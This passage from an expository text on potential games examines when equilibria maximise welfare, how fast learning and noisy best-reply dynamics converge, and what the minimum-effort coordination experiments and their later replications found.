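If strategies are numbers that can vary continuously and $W$ is differentiable, the effect of a small joint change is, to first order, the sum of the effects of the individual changes. At an equilibrium no small individual change helps, so no small joint change helps to first order either. If $W$ is also concave, its graph never rises above its tangent plane, so for any other profile $t$

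$$W(t)\le W(s)+\sum_i\frac{\partial W}{\partial s_i}(s)\,(t_i-s_i).$$

At an equilibrium $s$, every term in the sum is zero or negative, so $W(t)\le W(s)$ and the equilibrium maximises $W$.

Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, proved a stronger result about correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a strategy profile at random and privately tells each player their part, and no player gains by deviating from it. If payoffs are bounded, strategy sets are convex and the potential is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of profiles that maximise the potential. If the strategy sets are also compact and the potential is strictly concave, there is only one correlated equilibrium.

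Smoothness alone isn't enough. Suppose each neighbour can choose any level of participation $a_i$ between 0 and 1, with the same formula for $W$. If all three choose the same level $a$, then $W=3a^2-1.5a$, which falls at first and then rises at an increasing rate. So $W$ is smooth but not concave, and all three staying out is still an equilibrium.

Concavity alone doesn't guarantee that every equilibrium maximizes welfare either. Suppose two players choose efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$, and total welfare is $W=2\min(e_1,e_2)-\frac12(e_1+e_2)$, which is concave but has a kink wherever the efforts are equal. From equal efforts, a player who raises theirs by 1 lowers $W$ by ½, and a player who reduces theirs by 1 lowers it by 1½. Every pair of equal efforts is therefore an equilibrium, although $W$ rises by 1 whenever both players raise their efforts by 1.

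Restricting strategies to whole numbers can also create bad equilibria. Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, gives an example in which two players both receive

$$v=-x_1^2-x_2^2+x_1x_2+\tfrac13x_1+\tfrac12x_2 .$$

If each player can choose any number from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium is at $x_1=7/18$ and $x_2=4/9$, where $v$ is highest. If they can choose only 0 or 1, both matching profiles are equilibria, because $v$ is 0 when both choose 0 and −1/6 when both choose 1, but −2/3 or −1/2 when they choose differently.

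Ui's remedy is a condition on the potential. It applies to any two strategy profiles that are two steps apart, where a step changes one player's strategy by one unit. If the two profiles have different potentials, some profile one step from each must have a higher potential than the lower of the two. If their potentials are equal, some such profile must have at least that potential.

Under this condition, every pure equilibrium maximises the potential. The potential never rises on a walk from an equilibrium towards any other profile that moves to the best available profile at each step. The first step can't raise it. If a later step did, the profile just before the first rise would be no better than the one before it and worse than the one after, which the condition rules out.

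The neighbours' project fails the test because $W$ is 0 when nobody or exactly two neighbours take part, but −0.5 when one does. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The game with two agents and two sites also fails, because both ways of splitting up give a welfare of 14 and the profiles between them give only 10 and 4. Yet both of its pure equilibria maximise $W$ when $W$ is the potential.

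Besides full appropriation, Makowski and Ostroy's efficiency theorem requires noncomplementarity, which rules out changes that pay only if several people make them together. For example, nobody may want to make a new machine until someone makes its fuel, and the other way round. For a welfare potential, we can write the idea as

$$W(t)-W(s)\le\sum_i\,[W(t_i,s_{-i})-W(s)],$$

so that a joint change from $s$ to $t$ is worth no more than the individual changes added together. If $s$ is an equilibrium, the right side can't be positive, so no other profile is better. In the neighbours' project, going from nobody to everybody raises $W$ by 1.5, but the three individual changes add up to −1.5.

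### How long improving moves take

If players move one at a time and only for gains of at least $\delta$, each move raises $W$ by at least $\delta$, so there can be at most $(W_{\max}-W_{\min})/\delta$ moves. In the neighbours' project, this bound is 2/0.5 = 4.

If gains can be tiny compared with the range of $W$, play can take a long time to reach an equilibrium. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and every player receives all of $W$. Let $W$ be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the profiles 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110, and −1 at the other three. Starting from 000, each step has only one improving move, so the players need four moves to reach 110, although it differs from 000 in only two strategies. The longest such path has 13 moves with five players and 50 with seven.

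In the network game with equal cost shares, Anshelevich and colleagues show that players who always choose their best reply can take exponentially many moves in the number of players, though two players reach an equilibrium in polynomial time. They also cite a result of Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar that finding even one equilibrium in a related routing game is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum by simple improving steps. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Making $W$ the potential does not remove this difficulty, because finding a pure equilibrium then means finding a local maximum of $W$.

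The guarantee also depends on players taking turns. Suppose the two agents at the two sites are paid their marginal contributions and both start at A. Each would gain 4 by moving to B while the other stayed. If both move at once, they end up together at B, where each would gain 10 by going back alone. If they keep moving at the same time, $W$ alternates between 10 and 4. If they took turns, the first move would raise $W$ to 14.

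### Learning from past play

In fictitious play, each player plays a best reply to the frequencies of the others' past choices. Monderer and Shapley proved that these frequencies approach equilibrium in any finite game with an exact potential.

The frequencies of play can converge to an equilibrium while the players keep failing to coordinate. Suppose both agents start at A and then use fictitious play. An agent who expects the other to be at A with probability $p$ gets $10(1-p)$ on average at A and $4p$ at B, so A is better when $p < 5/7$. Both agents have the same history, so if they break ties in the same way, they always make the same choice. They play A, B, A, A, B, A, A and so on, and the share of A approaches 5/7.

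It is an equilibrium for each agent to choose A with probability 5/7. If they randomised independently, $W$ would average 11.1, but they always go to the same site, so it averages 5/7 × 10 + 2/7 × 4, or about 8.3.

Many learning algorithms guarantee "no regret": in the long run, a player does at least as well on average as the best single action would have done. In general this is a weak guarantee, because it only ensures that play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In these equilibria a mediator advises the players, and no player would gain by committing to one action before hearing the advice. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* notes that everyone in such an equilibrium may be using strategies that are always worse than some alternative. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*,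 characterise the games that have only one coarse correlated equilibrium, where no-regret learning can lead to only one outcome.

A stricter condition, no internal regret, also requires that a player could not have done better by replacing one action with another every time they used it. When all players meet this condition in a finite game, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Neyman's theorem implies that these equilibria are all mixtures of welfare maxima if the welfare potential is smooth and concave, but it requires convex strategy sets, so it does not cover finite games. Ui left open whether a similar result holds for discrete strategies.

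### Games that are nearly potential games

In exact potential games, no-regret algorithms that explore a little come close to a Nash equilibrium. To study other games, *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* uses the split into potential and cyclic parts described earlier to measure how much of a game's incentives belong to the potential part. Among randomly generated games, learning rarely converged when this measure was below 0.4 and mostly converged when it was above 0.6. The average value of the measure fell as the number of players or actions increased.

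Among economic games, the measure was very low for all-pay auctions with complete information, where even losing bidders pay their bids, and the algorithms did not converge. It was much higher for first-price and second-price auctions and for contests in which a player's chance of winning rises with their spending, and the algorithms converged in these games.

Learning in a potential game does not necessarily lead to high welfare. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma is an exact potential game, but its players learn to defect.

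To draw conclusions about welfare, we need $W$ itself to be an approximate potential. If its error is $\varepsilon$, any move that gains a player more than $\varepsilon$ raises $W$. If players move one at a time and only for gains above $2\varepsilon$, each move raises $W$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Play therefore ends after fewer than $(W_{\max}-W_{\min})/\varepsilon$ moves, when no one can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by moving. In the energy pool with the mid-market rate, each household that joins gains less than the error, so this argument doesn't rule out their joint loss.

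### Noisy replies

Mistakes can help a group leave a bad equilibrium. In a common model, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders, and chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to $e^{u_i/\mu}$, where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $\mu$ measures the amount of noise. When $\mu$ is near zero, the player almost always chooses the best reply, and when it is very large, all strategies are about equally likely.

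Take two profiles $s$ and $s'$ that differ only in player $i$'s strategy. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, divided by the probability of moving back, is

$$e^{[u_i(s')-u_i(s)]/\mu}=e^{[W(s')-W(s)]/\mu}.$$

If the players spend a share of time proportional to $e^{W(s)/\mu}$ at each profile $s$, moves back and forth between any two profiles balance, so these are the long-run shares. The players therefore spend the most time where $W$ is highest. If the game has a different potential, the same argument applies with that potential in place of $W$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the players spend most of their time defecting.

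For the neighbours' project, the formula gives the following results.

| Noise $\mu$ | Time with all three taking part | Time with nobody taking part | Average number of decisions before someone joins, starting from nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 4% | 4 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 0.2% | 8 |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 22,000 |

With less noise, the neighbours spend more of their time in the best equilibrium in the long run, but they take longer to leave the bad one. At $\mu=0.05$, a neighbour who reconsiders when nobody is taking part joins about once in 22,000 times, so a group that starts with nobody taking part may never reach this long-run behaviour.

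### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known evidence on which equilibrium people reach is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). $W$ is not an exact potential of the paper's main game, and $W$ and the game's exact potential are highest at opposite ends of the scale. The details below come from *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991).

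Groups of 14 to 16 students chose an effort from 1 to 7 in each round, without communicating. A student who chose $e_i$ earned, in dollars,

$$u_i=a\min(e_1,\dots,e_n)-b\,e_i+0.60,$$

with $a=0.20$ and $b=0.10$. After each round the experimenters announced only the lowest effort. If everyone chose 7, each student earned \$1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned \$0.70. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned \$0.10.

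Any effort level is an equilibrium if all players choose it. A player who raises their effort pays 10 cents a unit without raising the minimum, and one who lowers it saves 10 cents a unit but loses 20 cents a unit because the minimum falls.

The game has the exact potential

$$P=a\min(e_1,\dots,e_n)-b\sum_je_j ,$$

because the minimum is common to all the payoffs and every other term depends on one player's own effort. With 15 students at a common effort $e$, the potential is $0.2e-1.5e=-1.3e$, which is highest at $e=1$. Total payoff is $15(0.1e+0.6)$, which is \$10.50 at effort 1 and \$19.50 at effort 7.

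In the first round, 31% of the students in the large groups chose effort 7 and 2% chose effort 1. By the tenth round, 72% were choosing effort 1.

The experimenters then set $b$ to 0 for the same groups, so that effort cost nothing. The potential becomes $0.2$ times the minimum and is highest at effort 7. Total payoff is 15 times the potential plus a constant, so it is a weighted potential and is also highest at 7. In the first round without the cost, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. Bad equilibria still existed, because when two or more students choose the minimum, none of them can raise it alone. But choosing 7 could never lower a student's payoff. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of the students were choosing effort 1 within five rounds.

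Some of the students also played in pairs with the original payoffs. With two players, the potential is $0.2e-0.2e=0$ at every common effort, so it doesn't favour any of them.

| Treatment | Effort with highest total payoff | Effort with highest potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 players, $b=0.10$ | 7 | 1 | 72% at effort 1 by round 10 |
| 14–16 players, $b=0$ | 7 | 7 | 96% at effort 7 by round 5 |
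| Pairs, new partner each round, $b=0.10$ | 7 | No difference | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout, $b=0.10$ | 7 | No difference | 90% at effort 7 within 7 rounds |

Crawford treats the fixed pairs separately because a student who meets the same partner again can choose a high effort to encourage them to do the same.

Monderer and Shapley noticed that the potential's maximum predicted the results for large groups, but said this might be a coincidence. Their theory explains why the maximum is an equilibrium, but not why students who care only about their own earnings should choose it over the other six.

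One possible reason is that extra effort is riskier in a larger group. An extra unit of effort costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else chooses at least as much, so it is profitable on average only if the probability of this is above one half. If each of 14 others does so independently with probability 95%, the probability that all of them do is only 49%, compared with 95% for a single partner.

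If payments made $W$ the potential, an extra unit of effort would still cost 10 cents but would earn \$3 when everyone else chose at least as much, so it would be worth making if the chance of this were above 1 in 30. Everyone choosing effort 1 would still be an equilibrium. The payments could not sum to zero at every profile, because the minimum is an interaction among all the players.

### Later tests

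Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, designed an experiment around the potential. They point out that the earlier design of Van Huyck and colleagues was an extreme test. With payoffs measured in units of $a$, so that effort costs $c=b/a$ per unit, the potential at a common effort $e$ is $e-nce$. It is highest at the greatest effort if $nc<1$ and at the least effort if $nc>1$. In the earlier design's large groups, $nc$ was 0 or about 7.

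Goeree and Holt used values of $nc$ closer to 1, namely 0.5 and 1.5. Pairs of students chose any effort from 110 to 170, with a new partner in each of ten rounds, and each earned the lower of the two efforts minus $c$ times their own. The cost $c$ was ¼ in three sessions and ¾ in three others. Total payoff was highest when both students chose 170, at either cost. The cost did not affect the equilibria or anyone's best reply, so theories in which players simply adjust towards best replies predict no difference.

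Average effort started near the middle of the range in both treatments. In the last three rounds it was 159 with the low cost and 126 with the high cost. Every choice was above the midpoint of 140 with the low cost, and almost every choice was below it with the high cost.

To predict these averages, Goeree and Holt maximise a "stochastic potential", the expected potential plus $\mu$ times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the players' choices. Setting $\mu=7.4$, estimated from the same data, gives predicted averages of 154 and 126. They used this estimate to predict new sessions with groups of three. When $c=1/2$ and $nc=1.5$, efforts fell and ended near the predicted average of 129. When $c=1/10$ and $nc=0.3$, efforts rose and reached the top of the range after round 7, well above the prediction of 154.

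Sessions with identical payoffs also ended at different average choices. In one of the high-cost sessions with pairs, students started lower than in the others and finished at an average of 112. Goeree and Holt acknowledge that their equilibrium model does not explain this effect of early choices.

Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, models players who begin with different guesses and move part of the way towards the latest announced result, with random differences between them that shrink to zero over time. When the announced result is the minimum choice in a large group, any disagreement puts it below the average choice, so the group drifts down. There is no such drift when the result is the median. In a companion experiment, Van Huyck and his co-authors made payoffs depend on the median effort of nine people, and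 groups settled at the median of their first round.

Both explanations fit the collapse in large groups. The effect of cost in Goeree and Holt's experiment favours the potential explanation, since changing the cost does not change best replies. Crawford's model better explains why similar groups end at different effort levels and stay there.

Other experimenters have repeated the collapse many times. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, list replications with 6 to 14 players and the same payoffs, and others with similar payoffs. They report that groups do better when the efficient equilibrium pays more, when effort costs less, or when players have more rounds and finer choices of effort. In two-player games with a similar structure, letting both players send messages beforehand eliminated the problem. They conclude that failure to coordinate is probably the exception, both in the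 laboratory and outside it.

A higher effort cost can leave people better off. Myung and Romero, in *Designing Experiments with Computational Testbeds*, find that groups reach a low effort sooner when the cost is higher, and that the average payoff first falls and then rises as the cost increases.

Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022), in *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, asked players in a repeated minimum-effort game what minimum they expected from the others. Many systematically chose more effort than that, which lowers a player's payoff in that round if the expectation is correct. When $W$ is an exact potential, improving moves by single players can't take a group out of a bad equilibrium, but players who accept a loss for a few rounds may be able to lead the group out.
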